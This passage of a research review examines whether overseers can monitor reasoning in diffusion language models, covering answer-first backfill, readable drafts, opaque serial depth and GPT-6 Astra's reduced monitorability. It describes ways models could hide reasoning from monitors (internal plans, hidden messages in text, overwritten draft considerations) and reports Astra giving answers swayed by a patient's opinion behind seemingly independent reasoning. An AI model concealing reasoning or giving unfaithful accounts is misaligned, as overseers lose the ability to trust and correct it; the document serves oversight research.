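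| LLaDA | One attempt, free order | One attempt, left to right | 128 attempts, free order | 128 attempts, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| MATH-500 | 30.4 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| HumanEval | 40.5 | 34.5 | 67.1 | 83.0 |
| MBPP | 40.7 | 34.9 | 67.1 | 78.7 |

Free order did better on all four tests with one attempt at each problem, but left-to-right order did better on all four with 128 attempts. On HumanEval, a programming test, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order, given 1,024 attempts at each problem.

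Ni and colleagues also varied the block size, starting from blocks of one token, which is left-to-right order. As the blocks grew, pass@k on HumanEval fell steadily for 8, 32 and 128 attempts. Raising the temperature made the free-order texts more varied, but even at its best temperature, free order scored lower than left-to-right order.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether diffusion models reason before they conclude because they measured different things. Yu and colleagues compared the timing of the final answer with that of the reasoning as a whole, in a single block of 256 tokens. Ni and colleagues looked at connectives such as "therefore", mostly in blocks of 32 tokens. A model that generates text in blocks of 32 can't write the end of a long solution before its beginning. At most, it can settle the rest of a sentence or two before filling in the "therefore".

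A connective filled in late is also weak evidence that the stated reasoning is false. Suppose the draft already contains "12 × 3 = 36" and "the total is 36". The model is then nearly certain to put "so" between them, and the word is correct because the total follows from the product. A human editor might also add it last. The low entropy shows that "so" didn't lead the model to the total, but it doesn't show whether the multiplication did. Pass@k can't show this either, because it measures the variety of the solutions, not how the model reached each one.

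For an overseer, the main lesson from Ni and colleagues is that the logical words are the least reliable guide to how a diffusion model reached a conclusion. Yu and colleagues found that the calculations do sometimes come before the answer, mainly when the answer is hard enough that the model settles on it late.

### Convergence time as a test of faithfulness

A diffusion model's log can show when an answer settled, which its finished text can't. Let a_t be the leading answer after denoising step t, and let T be the last step. The answer's convergence time is the first step after which it never changes:

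$$t_A = \min\{\,t : a_s = a_T \text{ for all } s \ge t\,\}$$

An overseer can compute the same figure for each part of the reasoning and see which part settled first. A diffusion model predicts the answer at every step, whereas Boppana and colleagues had to train probes or interrupt the model to get a similar record from autoregressive models. Engels and colleagues say that if future diffusion models reason further out of order, it will take more work to find out which tokens helped to produce which, but the order of the predictions will still offer some insight.

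*Answer First, Reason Later* classifies a response as answer-first if the model commits the answer before the median token of the reasoning that appears before it in the text. Any reasoning committed after the answer is backfill. For example, if a model commits five reasoning tokens at steps 4, 9, 15, 22 and 30 and the answer at step 12, the median is 15, so the response is answer-first and the last three tokens are backfill.

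In basic masked diffusion, backfill is strong evidence that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer, because text written after the answer is committed can't have influenced it. The text may still describe a calculation that the network did internally. Backfill is harder to interpret in DiffusionGemma, because its sampler can drop an answer it has accepted, and self-conditioning lets reasoning that isn't yet in the draft affect the next step.

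A model's early leading prediction is weaker evidence of a settled answer than an early commit. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, recorded when LLaDA's leading prediction first matched the correct answer on GSM8K. This happened within the first half of the steps in 97.2% of cases when the sampler chose positions at random, but in only 24.2% when it committed the most confident tokens first. Adding "Answer:" after the space for the reasoning raised the lower figure to 75.8%.

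These figures include only the runs that ended with the right answer, so they leave out every case where an early answer was wrong or the model abandoned a right one. The two sampling methods also used different block sizes. With confidence-based sampling, LLaDA wrote eight blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, so it had not reached the end of the text by the halfway point. With random sampling, it used a single block of 256 tokens, and by halfway it had filled in about half of the positions, which could be anywhere in the text. Half of a solution may well contain enough of the working to determine the answer, so an answer that converges at that point could depend entirely on the reasoning written so far.

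An answer that settles late doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful either. On the hardest formula in ReasonOrderQA, LLaDA's answers settled around step 203, after the model had found the right numbers, yet nearly all the answers were wrong. An uncertain answer settles late whether or not the model is using its reasoning.

The log is therefore most useful for choosing where to intervene. An overseer could stop the program just before the answer converges, change a number in the draft reasoning, and let the program continue. If the answer changes to match, the reasoning was necessary in Jia and colleagues' sense. If the answer stays the same across many such edits, the reasoning is probably post-hoc. The overseer would also need to edit words that shouldn't matter, as a control.

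Developers have a reason to make this problem worse, because waiting for the reasoning takes time. Li, Zhou and colleagues used early convergence to build Prophet, which measures the gap between the two leading candidates at each answer position. Once the average gap is large enough, Prophet fills in every remaining position in a single step. This reduces the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy, but any reasoning that Prophet fills in during that last step can't have contributed to the answer.

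## Reading the drafts between denoising steps

A log of when an answer settled is more useful if an overseer can also read the draft at that point. This is straightforward in LLaDA and Dream, because only the partly filled text passes from one step to the next. DiffusionGemma also passes on self-conditioning vectors, one list of numbers for each position, which nobody can read directly.

Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency is whether people can understand each intermediate state of the computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those states to reconstruct how the model arrived at its output.

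Suppose a model has to work out 15% of 80, and its leading answer is 8 after one step and 12 after the next. Anyone can read both answers, though the 8 would be hidden if the first state were a list of numbers that nobody could translate. The drafts don't show how the model got from 8 to 12. It may have taken 10% of 80 and added half as much again, or it may have replaced a bad guess with a better one. Variable transparency is therefore high, but algorithmic transparency is low.

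Left-to-right text isn't fully transparent in the second sense either. Du and colleagues tested whether AI judges could pick out the reasoning steps that changed a model's chance of reaching its answer. Capable judges did better than guessing from how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. A judge trained for the task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, but not on solutions with right ones. A diffusion model's drafts should therefore be compared with a transcript that people can read but only partly explain.

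### Turning the vectors back into words

The self-conditioning vector for position i is the weighted average of embeddings described earlier:

$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e_v$$

where p_i(v) is the probability of token v at that position and e_v is its embedding. A small network transforms this average, and the model adds the result to the embedding of whatever token the canvas holds there.

If the model gives "New" a probability of 0.55 and "San" 0.40, it could in principle encode information in how it spreads the remaining 0.05 across thousands of other tokens. This information would reach the next step, but a person looking only at the leading candidates would miss it.

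Engels and colleagues therefore erased the small probabilities and measured whether the model got worse. In one version, they kept only the eight highest probabilities. In another, they kept only those above 0.03. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so the 0.05 in the example would be split into about 262,000 equal parts. They did this at every position and every step, on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

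DiffusionGemma scored as well with either eight tokens or the 0.03 threshold as it did without the restriction. Keeping fewer tokens tended to lower its scores. The model never saw such an even spread in training, so the experiment may exaggerate how much it needs the discarded probabilities. This makes the unchanged scores more convincing. A developer could also leave the restriction on in normal use, which would prevent the model from using the small probabilities. The experiment shows only that the model doesn't need them on these tests.

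The remaining probabilities are still exact, so a blend of 0.55 and 0.40 differs slightly from a blend of 0.56 and 0.39. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses such differences. Rounding the probabilities would test this.

### What the candidate words are

A short list of tokens helps an overseer only if the tokens make sense. Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model wrote up to four canvases per prompt and took all 48 steps on each. The researchers sorted the candidate tokens into five groups by comparing them with the finished text. The examples below are invented and refer to the fourth position of "They moved to New York yesterday".

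| Group | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final token | The token that ends up at this position | New |
| Adjacent token | A token that ends up within 10 positions | York |
| Similar to final | One of the 50 tokens with the closest embeddings to the final one | new |
| Similar to adjacent | The same, for a token within 10 positions | today |
| Other | None of these | invoice |

Under the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the candidates fell into one of the first four groups, even at the earliest steps. (One caption in the paper gives the threshold as 0.3, apparently by mistake.) Under the top-eight rule, many candidates counted as "other", especially at late steps, because by then the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are just the next in the ranking. Those seven are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that the tokens carry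 hidden reasoning. The threshold avoids this problem because it drops such tokens without reducing performance.

So most of what DiffusionGemma passes between steps seems to be guesses about the text it is writing. But a candidate can match any of 21 positions, each with 50 similar tokens, so more than a thousand different tokens may count as explained. A comma or "the" will often match by coincidence. Scoring the candidates against an unrelated answer would show how much of the 85% is due to chance.

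An average can also hide the cases an overseer cares about most. If 10% of the 300 candidate words in an early draft were unexplained, 29 of those 30 might be harmless and the other might be the name of a test file that the model later tampers with. Everyday conversations also give a model little reason to store intermediate results, so harder problems might produce stranger drafts. The researchers also left out positions that held an end-of-text token, which take up most of the canvas when an answer is short. If the model used those positions for rough work, the 85% wouldn't reflect it.

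The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites this work as evidence that the vectors map to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency". The experiments support the claim that the vectors map to readable tokens, and they matter for estimates of how much hidden computation the model can do. But they concern variable transparency, not algorithmic transparency. Engels and colleagues regard algorithmic transparency as harder to achieve for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones, and offer only case studies of it.

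### Words without a settled place

In some of these case studies, the model seems to have chosen a word before choosing where to put it. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. When they asked for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the word "bracket" was likely at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before it settled into its final places. Line breaks spread over even more positions.

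Adding up a word's probabilities across positions gives the expected number of times it will appear in the text. If "bracket" has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at three neighbouring positions and almost zero elsewhere, its expected count is about one, and only its position is uncertain. An overseer can read this kind of draft fairly easily.

Smearing didn't occur when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, in which each number determines the next (halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one). The model couldn't guess more than one number ahead, so it had no future words to spread around.

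In sequence smearing, a draft mixes two or more versions of a whole passage. The researchers saw this in the question about square numbers, as the model moved from a two-digit answer to a one-digit one. At step 3, the draft mixed the two versions about equally, and by step 4 only the one-digit version was left. The table uses invented wording to illustrate the difficulty.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
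|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit version | 9 | squares | lie | between | them |
| Two-digit version | 1 | 2 | squares | lie | between |

With each position split about evenly between two tokens, the five positions can be read in 32 ways, only two of which are the model's candidate versions. Taking the most likely token at each position could give "1 squares squares lie between". The draft stores a separate distribution for each position and doesn't record which tokens belong together, which is also why sampling can produce "New Angeles". To find out which tokens belong together, an overseer could fix the first token as "9", run another step, and see which later tokens become more likely.

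Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and later picks one. Candidates that differed in meaning, such as an honest report and a misleading one, would be a serious problem for oversight. The researchers suspected that this might happen but found no convincing evidence of it. In the squares example, the candidates differed mainly in spacing.

### A necessary step that disappears

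A draft can also contain a step that the finished text leaves out. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each term is the sum of the two before it, but to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. If the sequence starts with 5 and 8, the next terms are 13, 21 and 34, so the correct output is 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34. Calculating 21 requires adding 8 and 13, but 13 never appears in the output.

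When DiffusionGemma solved the problem, it often wrote the 3 first, then filled in the later terms and changed the 3 to "Gold" once those terms had stabilised. The researchers call this intermediate-context reasoning. A left-to-right model would have to write "Gold" straight away and keep track of the 3 internally. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do the task without written reasoning.

The reader loses little in this case, because the prompt explains what "Gold" means. The same process would be more worrying if a model wrote a consideration into its draft, chose a recommendation based on it, and then overwrote the consideration with something more acceptable. The final text would then omit the real reason for the recommendation, even if every sentence in it were true. Nobody has reported DiffusionGemma doing this.

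The evidence that the model used the 3 comes from watching the drafts. The arithmetic requires the value 13, but the network might have computed the later terms internally and written the 3 only as a by-product. Changing the 3 to a 4 partway through would test this. An experimenter would have to change both the token on the canvas and the self-conditioning vector, since either could carry the digit to the next step.

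DiffusionGemma sometimes kept the 3, and "Gold" was only its second or third choice at the end. Engels and colleagues think an early, confident prediction may be hard to undo, as with the wrong answers the model failed to correct.

### Looking inside a single step

The drafts show only the input and output of each pass of the network. To study what happens inside the network, researchers have adapted tools made for autoregressive models. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes such work on masked diffusion as still emerging.

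One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, stands for something a person can name. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Dream and LLaDA. One language model described each feature from the words that activated it most. To test each description, another model used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature.

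They also steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the internal state, then measured how strongly the feature's concept appeared in the text. Their score combines the increase in the concept's strength with the change in fluency. The table compares Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model it was adapted from, and shows the better score from two dictionaries for Dream.

| Layer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 27 |
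|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Dream-7B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Steering worked better in Dream than in Qwen at five of the six layers, and the gap was largest at the deepest. The difference may come more from the number of interventions than from the features, because the researchers steered Dream at each of 30 denoising steps and Qwen in a single left-to-right pass. Still, the repeated steps are a practical advantage for anyone who wants to intervene.

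Dream's features also kept changing after the program had fixed a token, particularly in the deep layers. The network recomputes its representation of every word as the text around it fills in, so a word that looks the same in ten drafts in a row may play a different part in the computation each time. The changes can't come from a hidden memory, since Dream passes only tokens between steps.

Findings about an autoregressive model may not carry over to a diffusion model made from it. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) scored the connections inside each model by how much they contributed to the right answer, and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring connections before and after conversion. The numbers of shared connections below are calculated from their overlap scores.

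| Task | Shared by Qwen2.5 and Dream | Shared by LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen2.5 to Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who received something in a short story | 324 | 162 | 17.5 to 20.4 |
| Give a year later than a stated one | 450 | 102 | 18.7 to 14.4 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 367 | 35 | 13.7 to 3.8 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target (Countdown) | 16 | 62 | 16.5 to 4.8 |

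A model can do the first two tasks from the preceding text alone, but the other two depend on the whole text. For those two, the important computation moved to much earlier layers, in the LLaMA pair as well. The number of shared connections is a less consistent indicator, since Dream kept 367 of them for missing phrases. Kong and colleagues also caution that conversion changes the training data as well as the method, so diffusion may not explain all of the shift.

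The logit lens, one of the simplest interpretability tools, translates an internal state into the tokens the network would predict if it stopped there. It works on DiffusionGemma's states between denoising steps, where the token experiments used it, but Engels and colleagues struggled to get good results from it on the layers within a step.

### Discarded drafts as evidence

The drafts show an overseer the answers a model preferred for a while and then dropped, which no left-to-right transcript contains. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected LLaDA's predictions at each of 64 steps on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The final answer was right in 68.5% of cases, but the right answer was the model's top prediction at some step in 80.5%. In about one problem in eight, the model had the right answer in a draft and lost it. These answers were predictions for positions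 still open, so the program could drop them without changing a committed token.

With 64 drafts, some will be right by luck, so a correct draft does not show that LLaDA could solve the problem. In one example, the leading answer was 25 at step 55 and 2 at the end. Since 2 is the first digit of 25, the model may simply have garbled the number, as LLaDA2.1-mini did in many of its wrong answers.

The researchers also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among the drafts, giving later drafts more weight. This raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on average across four tests, so the right answer can appear in a log and still be hard to identify.

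The overall pattern of the drafts may be more useful than any single draft. *DeMTS* compares ways of detecting hallucinations in answers to three sets of questions. Each score below is the percent chance that a detector rates a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a sound one.

| Evidence | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers, best method | 60.1 | 66.5 |
| Internal states, best method | 63.2 | 69.8 |
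| Denoising record, TraceDet | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| Denoising record, DynHD | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| Denoising record, DeMTS | 87.3 | 87.4 |

All three detectors that use the denoising record were trained on labelled examples, while several of the others need no training, so the comparison favours the record. When the researchers trained DeMTS on one set of questions and tested it on another, its average score fell to 73.5. But the record also seems to help without training. *TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds up the entropy of each token at the step when the sampler reveals it, giving later steps more weight, and reports results competitive with other detectors.

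These detectors rely mainly on the model's uncertainty, not on the words in the drafts. They can alert an overseer that an answer is probably wrong, but they don't show what the error is, and they might miss a lie that the model tells confidently.

### The cost of reading everything

DiffusionGemma writes a 1,024-token answer in four canvases, which at 12 steps each produces 48 drafts. Even with one candidate per position, the drafts contain 12,288 tokens, 12 times as many as the answer. Saving the full probabilities would take about 3.2 billion numbers. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that giving a monitor all this material would make its prompts much longer and more expensive, and they haven't tested whether it would help. Their monitors read only the model's final text, and did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4.

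They suggest leaving out duplicates and candidates that resemble the final text. An overseer could also read only some of the drafts, but which ones to read depends on the question. In an experiment with 100 prompts, *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) found that disturbing the early steps changed the meaning of a text, while disturbing later ones mostly changed its wording. This suggests that the early drafts are more useful for learning how a model chose its approach. Weng and colleagues found the late steps more informative for spotting errors. The choice is complicated by *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which found in three runs that the first steps weren't the ones where remasking changed the outcome most.

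DiffusionGemma often settles many tokens in a single pass, and even a complete log doesn't show which of them led to which. Some methods leave hardly any log. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that a model revising a finished program produces no sequence of partly masked drafts, because it has to choose what to edit in one pass.

Developers could also make the drafts less informative by training on them. *Time Is a Feature* describes a reward for keeping the same answer from step to step. Training LLaDA with this reward, without using the correct answers, improved its results on Countdown by an average of 24.7%. But a model can also get the reward by choosing an answer early and never changing it. The drafts would then look consistent whether or not the model had reasoned its way to the answer, and an overseer would no longer see the changes of answer that make the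 drafts worth reading.

Engels and colleagues propose a more direct test of the drafts' value. Researchers would train a version of DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising and keep that reasoning out of its final answer. They could then give one group of monitors only the answers and another group the drafts as well, and compare how often each group detected the strategic reasoning.

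## How much reasoning can happen without being written down

An overseer who reads every draft still misses any reasoning the network does between drafts, just as a reader of a chain of thought misses the computation between tokens. Reading is therefore a useful check only if the network can do little reasoning between one readable step and the next.

### The bounded-depth argument

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that ordinary autoregressive transformers meet this condition on hard tasks. Their argument has three premises:

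1. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write a token.
2. Any longer chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the tokens.
3. The tokens keep roughly their ordinary meaning, so people can read the reasoning that passes through them.

The limit comes from how information moves through the network's stack of layers. Each layer uses the results of the layer below for the current token and all earlier ones. Results therefore move up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down. The model can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom one only by writing a token and reading it in again. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and each can do one step of a calculation that takes 100 steps in sequence. The model needs at least four passes, so it has to write at least three intermediate tokens.

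The third premise is based on how models are trained. A model learns to use words by predicting text that people wrote, so the easiest way for it to take notes is to use words as people do.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to write reasoning down from the tendency to do so. Models often write out reasoning they could have done internally, and monitors can catch misbehaviour in that reasoning too. But a model could lose the tendency through training, or override it if it learned that someone was monitoring its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of the past success of monitoring depended on the need and how much on the tendency.

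### Objections to the premises

Many tasks that look sequential have a shortcut that lets a model do them in far fewer steps. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. Following the ball takes 1,024 steps, but a model could instead combine consecutive swaps in pairs, keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can do this kind of tracking with depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It proves the same for working out whether two points in a graph are connected, which underlies much multi-step reasoning.

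Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that some kinds of planning need long chains of computation if widely believed conjectures hold. But these results describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so they don't show how much planning a particular model can do in one pass. Korbak and colleagues concede that some harmful actions may take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

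The second premise holds for ordinary transformers, but developers can build models that carry internal results forward without turning them into words. Even for ordinary transformers, the premise guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read, but who can still use it to write down train times and the price of eggs. Similarly, a model could write out the harmless parts of a plan and keep the incriminating parts internal, if those are short enough.

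The third premise depends on how developers train the model. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to right answers, whether or not people can read it. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models drifted away from legible English. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable could also make the written reasoning less faithful. In theory, a transformer can even hide messages in ordinary-looking text without a detectable trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a developer who deliberately trained a model to do this would eventually succeed.

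### Two measures of hidden depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can do between readable states, because architectures differ in what they put in a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, or gates. For a network that computes a function f, they define

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \in C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

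where C is any circuit that computes f and P is any path through it from input to output. The size of C may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out a giant lookup table of every possible answer. They then mark the points in the computation that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of interpretable points and the next.

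Gates that run side by side don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because the circuit can first add four pairs, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. In practice nobody can find the shallowest possible circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. Their group, Redwood Research, works on AI safety. A state counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

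- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Developers have not since added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols.
- Developers have not altered the model to treat the output as a different kind of data.
- Training doesn't adjust the state by passing error signals back through it from later steps.

Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. A developer can calculate it from a model's design and training plan before building the model. But it doesn't detect illegible text, so a model's NLS depth would stay the same even if reinforcement learning gradually turned its chain of thought into gibberish.

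For a standard transformer with L layers, internal vectors of width d and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. In a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 (2¹²) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82, so the total is 32 × 82 = 2,624. Doubling the context adds only 32 and doubling the width adds 128, but doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

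If the model wrote a million tokens of ordinary reasoning, its depth would still be 2,624, because each token is a readable state. If it instead refined a draft over 48 steps and passed opaque vectors between steps, its depth would be about 48 × 2,624 = 125,952. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth was above 17,000.

The two papers count gates differently, so their figures aren't comparable. Consider max(0, a₁w₁ + a₂w₂), a typical small piece of a network in which the weights w₁ and w₂ are constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a multiplication, an addition and a cut-off at zero, for a depth of three. Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so the whole expression takes one gate. They also pack two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit number where they can. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen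 and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand, and Sheffield and colleagues calculated 1,954. (The approximation above gives 1,976.)

Neither measure shows how much useful reasoning a model does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth because it runs a long series of operations twice in each layer, rescaling just 16 numbers each time. These operations add 12,200 to its depth, but Sheffield and colleagues consider them incapable of any dangerous reasoning and regard the high score as a flaw in their own definition.

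Large differences between designs are more informative. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. They estimate that, if current trends in computing power continue, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, ordinary scaling would take about 19 years to match the increase that 48 opaque steps produce.

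### DiffusionGemma's two figures

Engels and colleagues applied the DeepMind measure to DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 26B, with a context of about 256,000 tokens. They calculated DiffusionGemma's depth twice, first assuming people can't interpret what passes between denoising steps, then assuming they can.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
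| DiffusionGemma, states between steps opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps interpretable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The lower figure relies on the experiment in which DiffusionGemma kept its benchmark scores when its self-conditioning vectors could carry only a few likely tokens.

The higher figure is a worst case because it assumes the model takes all 48 steps it is allowed, when it usually stops after 12 to 16. If every step adds the same depth, the two totals imply a fixed depth of 11,136 plus 12,435 per step. The depth for 12 to 16 steps would then be about 160,000 to 210,000, or 7.6 to 9.9 times that of Gemma 4.

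Writing a longer text doesn't increase the figure. The self-conditioning vectors reset to zero on every new canvas, so only finished tokens pass from one canvas to the next. A model with a larger canvas could do more of its reasoning before it has to produce finished, readable tokens, particularly if it also took more steps.

The ratios are approximate because Engels and colleagues used an automatic calculator, which overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28% compared with calculations by hand. The calculator also counts a sorting operation that sends tokens to different parts of the network and adds no real depth. This inflates the figures for both models in the table and probably explains why Gemma 4 26B scores higher than the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750. The sorting may not inflate every figure in the same proportion, so the true ratios could differ somewhat.

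### Whether readable vectors count as reasoning in words

Engels and colleagues consider DiffusionGemma's states between steps largely readable. Sheffield and colleagues cite this work as worthwhile but still classify DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth. The table applies their rules to the 32-layer example. The diffusion figures are approximate because attention across the canvas adds a little depth.

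| Design | What passes from step to step | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, with a written chain of thought | Tokens | 2,624 |
| Edit-based, inserting and deleting tokens | Tokens | 2,624 |
| Masked diffusion (LLaDA, Dream), 48 steps | Tokens and masks | 2,624 |
| Diffusion with self-conditioning (DiffusionGemma), 48 steps | Tokens and vectors | 125,952 |
| Continuous diffusion, 48 steps | Noisy embeddings | 125,952 |

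DiffusionGemma's vectors fail Redwood's test because each is a weighted mixture of token embeddings, and ordinary language-model training never uses such mixtures as input. They would still fail if they were permanently limited to a few likely tokens, because under Redwood's rules even an average of several sampled tokens is a different kind of data from text.

That seems too strict for DiffusionGemma today, since experiments suggest that people can read most of what its vectors carry. But developers can't run such experiments before they build a model, and the results may not hold for later models. Engels and colleagues say that their argument "is not airtight". They warn that more reinforcement learning or a different training method could make the vectors much harder to read, and that an overseer who labels a vector interpretable may mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless.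 The 1.1 figure therefore applies to one model that researchers had already inspected, while the 28.6 figure better indicates what the design would allow if the vectors became unreadable.

Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that interpretability tools can fully replace written reasoning, and predict that the tools will become less effective as models grow, but they don't test this. Engels and colleagues list as future work an experiment that would help show whether the extra depth matters in practice. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 would have to solve problems that require many sequential steps without writing out their reasoning. If DiffusionGemma did much better, repeating the test with the vectors restricted would show whether it had used them to reason.

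The two groups agree more about masked diffusion. By both measures, LLaDA has about the same depth as a single pass of the network. But neither group thinks this makes LLaDA as transparent as an autoregressive model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a chain of thought often states reasoning explicitly, which a series of drafts may not do.

Sheffield and colleagues go further and suspect that all text diffusion models will reason less legibly than autoregressive ones. A diffusion model works on the whole text at once, so its drafts are likely to look garbled, and they expect reinforcement learning to make this worse. They considered a rule that would also limit how much text a model may produce in each pass. They would accept a sentence but be concerned by 10,000 tokens, and DiffusionGemma's 256-token canvas is somewhere in between. They left the rule out of their main definition, partly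 because they didn't expect it to make much difference at present. They also note that limiting the text could encourage a model to pack hidden information into each word.

### Left-to-right models with hidden reasoning

An autoregressive model can also have high opaque depth, because writing tokens from left to right doesn't prevent it from passing other information along with them.

**Looped transformers** run some or all of their layers several times before writing each token. This gives the model more computation without more parameters. Running all 32 layers of the example model twice per token would double its depth to 5,248. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once, so looping is not necessarily worse for oversight than building a larger model. But a developer can add loops much more easily than layers.

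**Latent-reasoning models** replace some or all of the written reasoning with internal states. Coconut, a design from Meta, feeds the final internal state back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. With 1,000 such steps, the example model would have a depth of about 2.6 million. A related method still uses discrete tokens but adds new ones with no assigned meaning, which Sheffield and colleagues also treat as opaque. The full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design, writes ordinary tokens while passing an opaque state alongside them, so its text could look like a normal chain of thought even if much of the reasoning happened in the opaque state.

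Hidden memory can have the same effect over longer periods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model saves internal states from one conversation and builds on them in the next, the size of the network and the length of the text no longer limit the depth of its unwritten reasoning.

Some looped models can pass hidden reasoning between tokens even if each token gets only a few loops. MBaert (2026) explains how this could happen in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*. To save memory, a looped model might run 10 loops per token but keep only five cache slots for each token, so that loop 6 overwrites the result of loop 1. The first loop on the next token then reads the result of loop 6. The chain of hidden computation can therefore grow by about five loops per token, reaching about 5,000 loops after 1,000 tokens, even if the written words are filler. Sheffield and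 colleagues agree that such a model's depth would grow in proportion to the length of its text.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, writes its reasoning in words, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Most of the difference came from shorter reasoning, which sometimes left out the evidence a monitor needed or was missing altogether. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, but some tests still showed one. In one of these, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them.

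Astra can also do far more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated the length of mathematics problem, measured in time, that each model has an even chance of solving without written reasoning. It was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

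Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule as they reasoned, such as alternating capital and small letters. Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI also asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so it didn't need the written reasoning for a question this easy.

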